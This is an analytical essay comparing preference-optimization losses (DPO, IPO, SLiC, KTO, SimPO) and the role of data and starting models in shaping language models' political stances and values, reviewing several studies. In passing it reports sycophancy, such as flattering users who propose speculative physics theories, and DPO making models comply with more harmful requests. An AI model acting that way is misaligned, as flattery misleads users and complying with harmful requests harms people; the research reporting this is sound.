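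SLiC: h = 1/β.

KTO scores each answer separately. With equal weights λ and a fixed reference point z_0, its average loss comes to

λ·{1 − (2p − 1)·[σ(β(s(A) − z_0)) − σ(β(s(B) − z_0))]}.

When p is above 0.5, the loss falls as the difference in square brackets grows. Widening the margin always raises s(A) and lowers s(B), so the loss keeps falling and h has no finite optimum. The table gives the results with β = τ = 1.

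| Loss | Optimal margin h | Share of A at p = 0.6 | Share of A at p = 0.9 | Ratio of the two margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log[p/(1 − p)]/β | 60% | 90% | 5.4 |
| IPO | (2p − 1)/(2τ) | 52% | 60% | 4 |
| SLiC | 1/β | 73% | 73% | 1 |
| KTO | unbounded | 100% | 100% | none |

All four losses favor the majority's answer on both questions, but they differ in how much more firmly the model should side with the majority on the settled doctor question than on the contested immigration question. The last column measures this difference for the first three losses. β and τ cancel out of it, so retuning can't change it. A developer can therefore tune two of these losses to agree on one of the questions, but not on both. For example, with β at about 0.46, SLiC matches DPO's 90% on the doctor question, but it then also gives the majority's answer 90% of the time on immigration, where DPO gives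 it 60% of the time.

DPO and IPO are closer to each other. The expansion by Tang and colleagues matches DPO to IPO when τ is a quarter of β. With β = 1 and τ = 0.25, both losses give 60% on the contested question, where annotators are divided. The match fails as annotators approach agreement. At p = 0.9 DPO gives 90% and IPO 83%, and at p = 0.99 they give 99% and 88%.

This difference does not depend on using a fixed dataset. Calandriello and colleagues studied online versions of both losses, in which the current policy keeps generating the responses to compare. They prove that with two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO have different solutions unless the annotators split exactly evenly.

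### Why IPO limits the margin

The case for IPO starts from a general objective that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call ΨPO:

maximize E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy being trained, y′ comes from the distribution that produced the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)], gives the same optimal policy as DPO and RLHF. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q.

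The choice of Ψ determines how much a percentage point of approval counts. On the log-odds scale, going from 50% to 60% is a gain of about 0.4, and so is going from 99% to 99.3%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable, because a policy optimized on that scale gets as much credit for slightly increasing agreement where it is already nearly unanimous as for winning over another tenth of the annotators where they are evenly split. IPO gives every percentage point the same weight.

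Log-odds also have no upper limit. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives IPO's optimal margin between two responses as the difference in their rewards divided by τ, the strength of the KL penalty. IPO's reward is an average preference probability, which lies between 0 and 1, so the margin can't exceed 1/τ however strongly annotators agree. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that an unbounded reward, unlike a bounded preference, can dominate the KL term.

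Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three responses, a uniform reference policy and one label per pair. The first response beat the other two, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all its probability on the first response at every value of τ, while IPO stayed close to uniform when τ was large. They also describe the reverse problem, in which DPO drives the probability of a response that has never won a comparison toward zero. When a small dataset covers many possible responses, some appear rarely or only once, and these are likely never to win.

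RLHF has the same optimum as DPO in theory, but it overfits less in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to RLHF's separate reward model, which in practice never reaches the infinite rewards needed to fit unanimous labels exactly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this unintended protection.

Limiting the margin has a drawback. Some questions are settled for good reason, and a developer may want a model to side with a 99% majority of annotators at least 99% of the time. IPO can do this with τ at about 0.107, but it then gives the majority's answer 72% of the time when annotators split 60 to 40. DPO with β = 1 also meets the 99% requirement, and it gives the majority's answer 60% of the time on the 60–40 question. Which target is better depends on whether near-unanimous labels reflect real agreement or too few annotators.

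### KTO's theory of human utility

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that every loss of this kind contains a theory of how people value outcomes. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with monetary gambles, the typical person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain, and each further dollar gained or lost mattered less. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat s(y), the rise in a response's log-probability, as the outcome. They prove that DPO fits this scheme, with the rejected response as the reference point.

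However, the curves imply annotators who respond differently to losses. Gains level off for both imagined annotators, but losses level off only for KTO's, while DPO's keeps feeling them in proportion to their size. This explains KTO's unbounded margin in the table. As a DPO model leans further toward A, the objections of the 40% who prefer B count for more, until they balance the 60% who prefer A. Under KTO those objections level off, so the margin keeps growing in the majority's favor.

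KTO also drops DPO's assumption that only differences in reward matter. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every response's reward changes how much a person values those responses if the reference point stays fixed. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones can produce identical comparisons but different thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

The effect on values is clearest when the starting model favors the minority's answer. DPO's optimum can then still favor that answer, whereas KTO's update, with equal weights, always raises the odds of the majority's. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage when feedback is contradictory. But they also warn in their impact statement that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as John Rawls's, and could make people's preferences more alike if such models become widely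 used.

The weights can lessen this. With balanced data and λ_D at 1.5 times λ_U, the top of the recommended range, KTO raises the probability of both answers whenever the majority is smaller than 60%. That range gives gains at least as much weight as losses, whereas Kahneman and Tversky, whose theory KTO is based on, found that people weigh losses more heavily. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly judge text differently from money.

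Their experiments do show that the shape of the curve matters. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one epoch on UltraFeedback, replacing KTO's curve with one that is concave everywhere, like DPO's, lowered accuracy by 11 points on school math problems and by 9.4 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks. These are changes in ability, which provide little evidence about opinions.

A comparison of human and GPT-4 judges is more suggestive. Human raters preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO, which was a significant difference. With GPT-4 as judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant. People evidently noticed something that GPT-4's ratings largely did not reflect, but it may not have been a difference in values. The two methods were also trained at the same learning rate, although Ethayarajh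 and colleagues report that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's rate.

### SimPO's score and fixed margin

Meng and colleagues replaced the score, a ratio to the reference policy, with the average log-probability per token. They argue against using the summed log-probability because longer responses have lower totals. When the chosen response is the longer one, training has to inflate the probability of long text to score it above the rejected response. Without the division by length, their Mistral model wrote long, repetitive answers, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

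DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that a loss can change what a model favors, even just in length. The reference policy assigns lower log-probabilities to long responses, so DPO's ratio already cancels part of the length effect. Dividing by length therefore partly fixes a problem caused by dropping the reference policy.

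The fixed margin γ does move the target. In the two-answer example, let both answers have the same length and let u be the gap between their SimPO scores. At the optimum,

p·σ(γ − u) = (1 − p)·σ(γ + u).

With γ = 0 this gives DPO's log-odds, and the gap on the settled question is 5.4 times the gap on the contested one. The ratio falls to 4.9 at γ = 0.5, 4.2 at γ = 1 and 3.5 at γ = 1.5, and it approaches SLiC's ratio of 1 as γ grows. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 1.5, so in practice SimPO's ratio is roughly in line with DPO's and IPO's. They chose γ for other reasons. As γ increased, the model kept getting better at ranking unseen comparisons, but its win rate rose and then fell. At γ = 0, the Mistral model's win rate was 16.8%.

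SimPO's optimum differs more sharply from DPO's in how much of the starting model it keeps. Because SimPO's loss has no reference policy, its optimum favors the majority's preferred answer regardless of the starting model, provided the answers are equal in length. Real runs use small learning rates and may never reach that optimum.

### Finite data and short training runs

The table's β of 1 is far from common practice. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum gives the majority's answer 98% of the time on a 60–40 question. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results on Llama 8B with β = 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. At those values, both optima give the majority's answer more than 99.99% of the time, even when annotators split 51 to 49. SimPO with β = 2 and 200-token answers is similar, because dividing by length makes its effective β 0.01. At these settings, fully trained models would all give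 the majority's answer almost every time unless the reference policy leaned heavily the other way, so the differences in the table would nearly disappear.

Training normally stops well before that. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, so a model whose training stops earlier stays near the reference policy because its updates were few and small. Early in training, all the losses also give the two questions the same relative weighting, because at h = 0 the slope of every loss in the table is proportional to 2p − 1, which is 0.2 for the contested question and 0.8 for the settled one. Plain gradient descent on any of these losses therefore begins by widening the settled question's margin four times as fast as the contested one's.

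The losses diverge only later in training. The ratio stays at 4 throughout under IPO and climbs toward 5.4 under DPO. Under SLiC, it stays at 4 until the settled question reaches its target, and then the contested question catches up. Under KTO, the contested question follows the same path as the settled one at a quarter of the speed. With a β as small as 0.003, a typical run may end before these differences appear.

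Early stopping may also explain why DPO's unbounded target does less damage than the argument for IPO suggests. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves mention it as a partial remedy, and they tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible responses, leaving language models to future work. Meng and colleagues tuned both losses in four setups. DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.3 to 6.5 points higher in all four, though IPO scored higher on Arena-Hard in one. Win rates don't measure shifts in opinion, but a model that had collapsed onto a few memorized answers would probably have scored badly.

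Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the label can't show whether annotators would disagree about that pair. Under DPO and KTO, the optimal margin for each pair is unlimited, while under IPO it is 1/(2τ) for every pair. A model can learn that annotators are divided only by combining labels from similar prompts, which it can do because it uses the same parameters for all prompts.

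Suppose a dataset has 100 differently worded prompts about immigration, and the label favors open borders on 60 of them. If the network treats the prompts as interchangeable, it gives them all the same margin. The average loss is then the same as in the two-answer example with p = 0.6, so the targets in the table apply. If the network instead memorizes each prompt's label, it learns 60 margins in one direction and 40 equally large margins in the other.

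On a new immigration prompt, the memorizing network's margin might be roughly the average of its margins on similar training prompts, which is 0.2 times the size of a single memorized margin. For a topic on which annotators split 90 to 10, the average would be 0.8 times that size. The ratio between the two averages is again 4, and it is the same for DPO, IPO, SLiC and KTO because, under each loss, memorized pairs have margins of equal size whatever the topic.

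The different targets should therefore affect a model's opinions mainly when the model pools similar prompts and trains long enough, at a large enough β, for the losses to produce different results. This could be tested directly by training with several losses on prompts that each have many votes, then comparing the margins on contested and settled questions. The papers that introduced IPO, KTO and SimPO did not include such a test. How much a model pools prompts presumably depends more on which prompts the dataset contains, and which of them the starting model already represents as similar, than on the choice of loss.

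## The view that the data and the starting model decide the values

An offline preference loss can only weight differences that its dataset contains. On this view, a developer who cares about a chatbot's opinions on immigration should pay much more attention to the answers that annotators compared and to what the SFT model already writes about immigration than to the choice between DPO and IPO.

Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, argues that the direction of alignment comes from how developers generate candidate responses, collect judgments on them and turn the judgments into training examples. In Song's account, optimization algorithms update the model but do not by themselves determine that direction. Part of the dispute is about terms, because Song counts the choice between pointwise and pairwise training as a data decision, while Gorbatovski and colleagues treat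 it as a property of the loss.

### Why a shared stance cancels

Bhatia and colleagues use the term "value gap" for how far the chosen and rejected responses in a dataset differ in the values they express. A simplified model shows why the gap matters. Let v(y) be 1 if an answer supports open borders, −1 if it opposes them and 0 if it is neutral. Suppose one parameter, θ, controls the model's stance by adding θ·v(y) to each answer's log-probability before normalization. For any loss of the form f(βh), one pair then moves θ in proportion to

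−β·f′(βh)·[v(y_w) − v(y_l)].

If both answers support open borders, the bracket is zero whatever the choice of β or f. If the answers take opposite sides but annotators choose on other grounds, such as clarity, the bracket is 2 about as often as −2. The steps then cancel across the dataset, at least early in training, when f′ is the same for every pair.

A dataset with no value gap leaves a model's stance unchanged under DPO, IPO and the newer form of SLiC, but can change it under some other losses. Suppose both answers favor open borders in 80% of the pairs and oppose them in the other 20%, while the starting model is evenly split. DPO leaves θ unchanged. ORPO's SFT term, which ignores the rejected answers, pulls the model toward 80% support. KTO also initially moves the model toward the more common stance if desirable examples have a larger weight than undesirable ones.

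Real networks also have no separate parameter for stance. Training that favors confident prose, say, could shift opinions as a side effect.

### What the common datasets contain

Bhatia and colleagues looked for a value gap in UltraFeedback and in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They retrieved the entries closest in topic to their test questions and classified each response's stance using the method they had applied to the models' answers. Most chosen and rejected responses took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone and writing style.

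Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) got a similar result in *Value Imprint* using different categories. Five annotators sorted 6,501 HH-RLHF entries into seven kinds of value, and the researchers trained a classifier on those labels to sort the rest. "Wisdom/knowledge" accounted for 33.84% of chosen entries and 33.71% of rejected ones. "Justice and human/animal rights" accounted for 1.76% of both.

These near-identical shares are weaker evidence than they look. Each HH-RLHF entry is a whole conversation, and the chosen and rejected versions are identical up to the last reply. The classifier takes at most 128 tokens, so for longer conversations its input included only text that both versions shared. Its labels also depend more on the topic than on the position taken. In one "justice" example, a user can't see what is wrong with hitting a dog, and a reply that agreed with the user could easily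 have received the same label. The audit is more convincing as evidence that such topics seldom come up.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how paired responses differ and whether annotators' choices follow those differences, two things that the value gap combines. Annotators can show a preference for a quality only if the two responses differ in it. For each of seven datasets, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a representation into features that people can often interpret, on the differences between paired responses. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

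Many of the strongest features concern presentation. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold text raise a response's win rate by 19 points. But annotators also respond to values, especially when judging whether a model should refuse a request. LMArena users penalize refusals by 31 points, often preferring toxic content instead, while HH-RLHF annotators penalize going along with violent or illegal requests by 14 points. In PRISM, annotators penalize definitive opinions by 8 points and declining to give any opinion on a controversial topic by 14.

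The common datasets can have a small gap on political stances and a large one on refusal, and a developer who mixes LMArena with HH-RLHF is training on contradictory preferences. Correcting the labels can have a large effect. When Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which users had voted against a refusal, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%) without lowering its other scores. They did not train a chatbot on the corrected data, so the size of the effect on a model trained with an offline loss is unknown.

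### Candidates that all sound alike

Paired responses often share a stance because the models that write them have similar tendencies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries which answers to everyday prompts they preferred, and collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. People differed widely on two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and physical and economic security versus self-expression. In English, almost all the models' answers were on the secular, self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

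A user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want an answer that draws on faith, but annotators can't choose such an answer if none of the candidates offers one. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional one 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single prompt raised this to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much this matters for training. They had a judge model label PRISM comparisons according to one value, for instance by always choosing the more traditional answer, and trained Llama models on the result. The trained model's answers beat the original's on the target value only about half the time when the candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, but around 70% to 90% of the time with the deliberately diverse candidates. The pattern held for SFT, DPO and GRPO,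 a reinforcement learning method. The prompts and the labeling rule stayed the same, so the improvement came from the candidates. This is the most direct evidence for the data-centered view, though DPO was the only offline preference loss they tried.

### How DPO changed Olmo's values

If a model's values depend mainly on contrasts in the data, preference training should change them noticeably when the pairs contrast refusal with compliance. Researchers in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, observed such a change in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The developers of this open model released the data and a checkpoint from every stage of training.

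The researchers used a test with 43,960 queries, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other without naming them. For each query, the test includes example answers that range from strongly opposing to strongly favoring each value. A judge model used these examples to score Olmo's answer from 0 to 6 on both values, and the value with the higher score won. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the wins to rank the values.

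The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO. It changed less during an earlier SFT stage on reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could verify. The researchers call values such as age-appropriateness and responsiveness to trauma "safe", and values such as luxury, goal orientation and sexual freedom "non-safe". Instruction SFT, which included explicit safety examples, raised the safe values in the ranking. DPO lowered them again, and they ranked low in the finished model.

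Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT sets most of a model's stances, which seems inconsistent with such large changes during DPO. But they trained on preference pairs that differed little in stance and measured stances on topics such as abortion, whereas many pairs in Olmo's DPO data differ in whether the model complies.

The Olmo rankings are also hard to interpret because a model's tendency to refuse can affect them. For a value such as intellectual property rights, the answer that favors it most is often a refusal, so a model that refuses a lot will rank it highly whatever its attitude to copyright. Across 12 leading models, the rankings of Claude models correlated strongly with how closely each value was tied to refusing, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 showed an equally clear negative correlation. When the researchers rebuilt the test with queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did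 not refuse and example answers that included no refusals, the correlation shrank but did not disappear. DPO may have changed one broad tendency, toward or away from caution, that affects the rankings of dozens of values.

A more direct measurement supports the finding about safety. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained models on Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo's DPO stage. After DPO, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so the change looks like a general shift toward compliance.

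### Predicting the change from the pairs

If the data decide the outcome, it should be predictable from the preference pairs alone. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and grouped its features into clusters, such as refusal phrases or religious topics. For each cluster, they calculated how much more often it appeared in chosen than in rejected responses within similar parts of the dataset. They then trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. These differences in the data accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9).

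That high figure doesn't measure how well the prediction carries over to unfamiliar questions, because the researchers drew the test prompts from Dolci itself. Many of the clusters also describe formatting or an "assistant-like" tone. When the researchers predicted changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² fell to 0.58, but this analysis revealed some narrow habits, including flattering users who propose speculative physics theories.

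The MATS researchers tried the harder task of predicting which of the 265 values would rise or fall. For every pair, they subtracted the model's internal activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one, then averaged the differences over the dataset to get a direction. They derived a similar direction for each value from the test's example answers. The more closely a value's direction matched the dataset's, the more they expected that value to rise.

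These predictions were mostly better than chance, and 1% of a dataset was enough to make them. But they often did little better than assuming that all values tied to refusal move together, and the researchers call their overall results somewhat inconclusive. The researchers were more successful at strengthening a change than at predicting one. DPO on all of HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs made Olmo less safe, and DPO on only the less safe half made it even less safe.

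### What the starting model contributes

The most instructive failure involved HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs. The method predicted that Olmo would become safer, because the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, but Olmo became less safe. The researchers attribute this to the chosen responses still being much less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself. Whether a pair makes a model safer can therefore depend on how safe the model already is.

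This case also poses a problem for the view that the loss matters little. The outcome depends on whether training makes the chosen response itself more probable, which a pairwise loss does not guarantee. A pointwise loss, or one with an SFT term, could give a different result on the same pairs.

In another experiment, the MATS researchers trained Olmo's SFT model with DPO on 16,000 pairs, then trained a second copy on the same pairs with chosen and rejected swapped. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses was equally large in both runs, but the swapped labels, which favored refusal, changed the model's values more. SFT had already made Olmo cautious, and it was easier to make the model more cautious than less.

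Bhalla and colleagues met a similar limit when they tried to add unusual traits on purpose, such as mentioning goblins in unrelated answers. They judged that preference training can hardly teach a behavior the SFT model almost never shows, at least without damaging the model more broadly. They therefore rewrote SFT responses for 5% of prompts before adding preference pairs for another 5%, and the model then mentioned goblins in half its answers to a general set of test questions.

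The starting model may also explain a null result from Stanford. Researchers there used DPO to train four copies of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, each on about 600 comparisons by PRISM annotators in one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. All the conversations were on neutral topics. To test whether a country's political opinions would come through anyway, the researchers compared each model's answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries.

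No model was reliably closer to its own country's opinions, and the Chilean and Mexican models matched their own countries slightly worse than they matched the other countries. All four were closest to American and British opinion, presumably because the original model was. A classifier distinguished the American model's writing from the British model's with 52.7% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for always guessing "American".

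One would expect this result if neutral pairs have no value gap, but the experiment can't establish that. The model was so small and the comparisons so few that DPO might have failed to transfer opinions even from openly political conversations, and the researchers did not test this.

### Evidence from a changed loss

Of these researchers, only Bhatia and colleagues compared offline preference losses with one another. The other studies show that changing the data can change a model's values a great deal, but they don't rule out a large effect from the loss. Even the 70% to 90% range that Zhang and colleagues report for diverse candidates allows for substantial differences between training methods.

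Bhalla and colleagues did change part of the loss while keeping the data fixed. They used reward shaping, which modifies DPO's implicit reward by adding or subtracting a score for a particular concept. With a score for refusal, models trained on the same Dolci pairs refused more harmful requests, and a larger weight on the score produced more refusals. So the pairs alone don't determine how often a model refuses. This is a somewhat unfair test of the data-centered view, however, because the refusal score adds information that the preference labels lack, which switching from DPO to IPO would not do.

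The same technique barely worked on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Few pairs in Dolci differ clearly in sycophancy. Increasing the weight brought the model back to roughly the SFT model's level of sycophancy, and increasing it further only lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks.

On political topics, the paired answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF also seem to differ little in stance, so different pairwise losses have almost no opportunity to instill different values. A fair test of whether the losses do so needs pairs in which the two answers clearly take opposite sides.

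## Experiments that change the loss and hold the data fixed

Bhatia and colleagues built pairs like these for *Value Drifts*. They used different methods to train models on the same prompts and answers, then measured each model's stances on their 550 questions about 11 topics. They conclude in the abstract that the algorithms "lead to different value alignment outcomes, even when preference data is held constant". But they tested only two offline preference losses, DPO and SimPO, with PPO for comparison, and they ran DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two.

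### Stances after supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues track two quantities. Drift magnitude is how much the share of answers taking a given stance changes from the start of a training stage to its end. If the share supporting immigration goes from 30% to 45%, the drift magnitude is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before that share comes close to its highest or lowest value.

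The study fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3B's answers by 38 points, while Alpaca barely changed the neutral share and raised support by 15 points. On abortion, WildChat raised the neutral share by 73 points. Most of these changes came within the first 9% of training.

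The datasets lean the same way. Among WildChat entries related to the test questions, 72% are neutral according to the main text and 63% according to an appendix. Among the related Alpaca entries, 67% express support according to the main text and 62% according to the appendix. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political opinions.

### Drift on ordinary preference data

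Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe the resulting drift as minimal. It was small for abortion, but some of the UltraFeedback changes for immigration and climate action were larger. The table shows the percentage-point change in the shares of supporting, neutral and opposing answers.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 / +1 | +7 / −13 / +6 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
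| Immigration | +11 / −10 / 0 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
| Climate action | +20 / −18 / −1 | +1 / −10 / +10 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points on data that supposedly contains almost no value gap. SimPO, PPO and DPO all made the models less neutral, but on immigration and climate action, SimPO and PPO turned neutral answers into supporting ones, while DPO turned most of them into opposing ones.

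One possible reason is that SimPO divides by length. If two answers share a stance but differ in length, the stance cancels exactly under DPO but not under SimPO. That wouldn't explain why PPO moved the same way as SimPO. The two had the same learning rate, so the pattern could also reflect the training settings.

### Pairs with opposite answers

Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that covered the 11 topics. To create a clear value gap between paired answers, they had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answer each prompt twice, once with instructions to support a position strongly and once with instructions to oppose it. For "What can we do to fight climate change?", the supporting answer lists strategies, while the opposing one warns of job losses and higher living costs. Because one model wrote both answers, they probably differ less in style than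 answers from two different models would.

In one set of runs, the supporting answer was always the chosen one. In another, the researchers swapped the labels. For Llama 3B fine-tuned on WildChat, the table gives the percentage-point change in the share of answers taking the chosen stance.

| Topic | DPO, support chosen | SimPO, support chosen | PPO, support chosen | DPO, oppose chosen | SimPO, oppose chosen | PPO, oppose chosen |
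|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +53 | +15 | 0 | +46 | +2 | +8 |
| Abortion | +84 | +43 | −1 | +90 | 0 | +1 |
| Climate action | +44 | +24 | +5 | +57 | +2 | +4 |
| Death penalty | +30 | −1 | 0 | +81 | −1 | +14 |
| Racism | −7 | +2 | 0 | +15 | +4 | +7 |
| Average of all 11 topics | +42 | +17 | 0 | +49 | +1 | +5 |

The differences are clear in the answers to a question about whether abortion should be legal and free. The fine-tuned model said it had no opinions and surveyed both sides. After DPO training toward support, it endorsed free access without restrictions. After SimPO, it still began by saying it had no opinions but then mostly made the case for abortion rights.

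Ability tests would not have revealed these differences. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the six preference-trained versions of this model all scored between 54.8% and 56.5%, including the two DPO models whose responses took opposite positions on abortion.

### A difference in direction or only in size

When the supporting answer was the chosen one, DPO and SimPO mostly moved the model in the same direction. DPO raised support on ten topics and SimPO on nine, but DPO's average change was about two and a half times as large, so the methods seem to differ here in how far they move the model.

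The results are harder to interpret when the chosen answers were the opposing ones. DPO made the model much more likely to give opposing answers. SimPO lowered support by 6 points on average, but neutral answers rose by 5 points and opposing answers by only 1. A developer who wanted a model that argued against the death penalty would have succeeded with DPO but not with SimPO, which left the model's answers on that topic almost unchanged.

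Even so, a weak push toward opposition can produce SimPO's pattern, because a model that has only started to move toward opposition can look as if it is becoming neutral. Suppose a model supports immigration in 30% of its answers, is neutral in 69% and opposes it in 1%. Training then multiplies the weight of opposing answers by some factor and divides the weight of supporting answers by the same factor. With a factor of 1.65, the shares become about 20%, 78% and 2%, so nearly all the lost support turns into neutrality. With a factor of 150, about two-thirds of the answers oppose immigration and almost none support it.

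This explanation doesn't fully fit the immigration results. DPO raised opposition by 46 points and SimPO by 2, but both lowered support by 6 points. If DPO pushed much harder than SimPO, it should have lowered support more.

The results on racism suggest a problem with the measure. DPO training on answers that supported racism lowered measured support for it by 7 points, and DPO training on answers that opposed it raised measured support by 18 points. GPT-4o judged whether each answer "supports the given topic of racism", and it may have counted some answers that called racism a serious problem as supporting the topic.

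PPO's apparent resistance to change also depends on the starting model. In models first fine-tuned on Alpaca, when the opposing answer was the chosen one, PPO raised opposition by 36 points on average and DPO by 27. PPO had the larger effect on eight of the 11 topics. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, but PPO evidently produced large changes here with the same kind of penalty. The Alpaca results call for some caution because the appendix gives the same drift magnitudes for Qwen 4B and Llama 3B, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

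*Histoires Morales* (2025) introduces a French dataset of moral and immoral actions and uses DPO to train models to prefer one kind or the other, depending on the labels. The effect was noticeable after 84 examples, and with 840 the models preferred the trained kind of action almost every time. The experiment didn't compare DPO with other losses. *MPO* (2025), a study of multilingual safety, includes IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO among the baselines for a new method. But ranking methods by safety wouldn't show whether two equally safe models disagree about what counts as harmful.

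### A twentyfold difference in learning rate

Bhatia and colleagues trained DPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and SimPO and PPO with 5×10⁻⁷. They say they took the DPO and SimPO settings from earlier work. All three methods ran for three epochs with the same batch size. They also all used Adam, so the learning rate strongly influences how far each step moves the model's parameters.

We can roughly estimate the mismatch by adding up the learning rates of all the steps in a run. With 9,453 pairs, three epochs and 32 pairs per batch, a run takes about 890 steps, and DPO reaches SimPO's total for the whole run at around step 60. Bhatia and colleagues saved their first checkpoint at step 100, so the DPO model had probably changed more by then than the SimPO model did in its entire run.

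A developer might still want to know what each method does at its recommended settings. But a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is ten times the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried for any loss in their main experiments. At a more typical rate, DPO might have moved the model's stances much less.

The regularization settings also differed. DPO used a β of 0.1, PPO used a KL coefficient of 0.05, and SimPO used a β of 2, which is equivalent to about 0.01 for 200-token answers. Equal values wouldn't have made the methods comparable, because these constants play different roles. A fairer comparison would match the methods on KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, but Bhatia and colleagues don't report it.

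*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trained models with DPO, IPO and KTO, using the same learning rate, data and random seed, and tested them on knowledge questions. At their best checkpoints, the three scored 56.0, 55.7 and 56.1. By the end of training, DPO and KTO had each fallen to about 54.5, and IPO to 46.0. Even with the same learning rate, therefore, whether the losses seem equivalent depends on when training stops.

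That experiment also departed from the original IPO by applying the usual target, 1/(2β), to the average log-probability per token instead of the total. For two 200-token answers, this makes the target about 200 times as large in total log-probability at the same β. A comparison that keeps the data, learning rate and β fixed can therefore still misrepresent a loss if the software implements it differently from the paper that introduced it.

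### Explanations that conflict with the gradients

Bhatia and colleagues attribute their results to the structure of the losses. If they were right, the differences would probably persist at matched settings, but several of their explanations are doubtful.

According to the paper, DPO strengthens stances the model already favors and only partly shifts it toward others. For immigration, the text reports that training toward opposition produced a drift of 0.46 in support, which would mean the training had the opposite of its intended effect. The full results show that opposition rose by 46 points and support fell by 6, so the text evidently has the wrong label. The corrected figure weakens the paper's claim, because 46 points is not much less than the 53-point rise in support produced by training toward support. Averaged over all topics, DPO moved Llama 3B slightly further toward opposition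 than toward support. Qwen 4B fits the paper's description better, with average gains of 44 points for support and 23 for opposition.

When training begins, h is zero for every pair, so DPO gives every pair the same weight, β/2, whether its chosen answer is common or extremely rare under the reference policy. This counts against their proposed explanation that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference policy already makes the chosen answer likely.

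A model's starting stance can affect the results even without any difference in weight. Suppose 20% of a model's answers support a position and 2% oppose it, and that training multiplies the odds of whichever stance is chosen by 20. Training for support would raise it to 83%, a gain of 63 points, while training for opposition would raise it to 29%, a gain of 27. The same change in odds produces a smaller visible change in the rarer stance. This would happen under SimPO too, so it is not evidence that DPO is especially likely to preserve the model's existing values.

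They also report, surprisingly, that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to the reference policy and reduces drift, and that their experiments with different values confirm this. In DPO's objective, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference, so a smaller β should allow more movement. They themselves describe the KL coefficient in PPO this way, with smaller values allowing larger drifts.

A smaller β shrinks DPO's gradient, which could slow training with plain gradient descent, but Adam should remove most of that effect. Alternatively, a very small β may have let the model move so far from the reference model that its answers deteriorated and GPT-4o classified more of them as neutral. Measuring KL divergence would help distinguish the two explanations.

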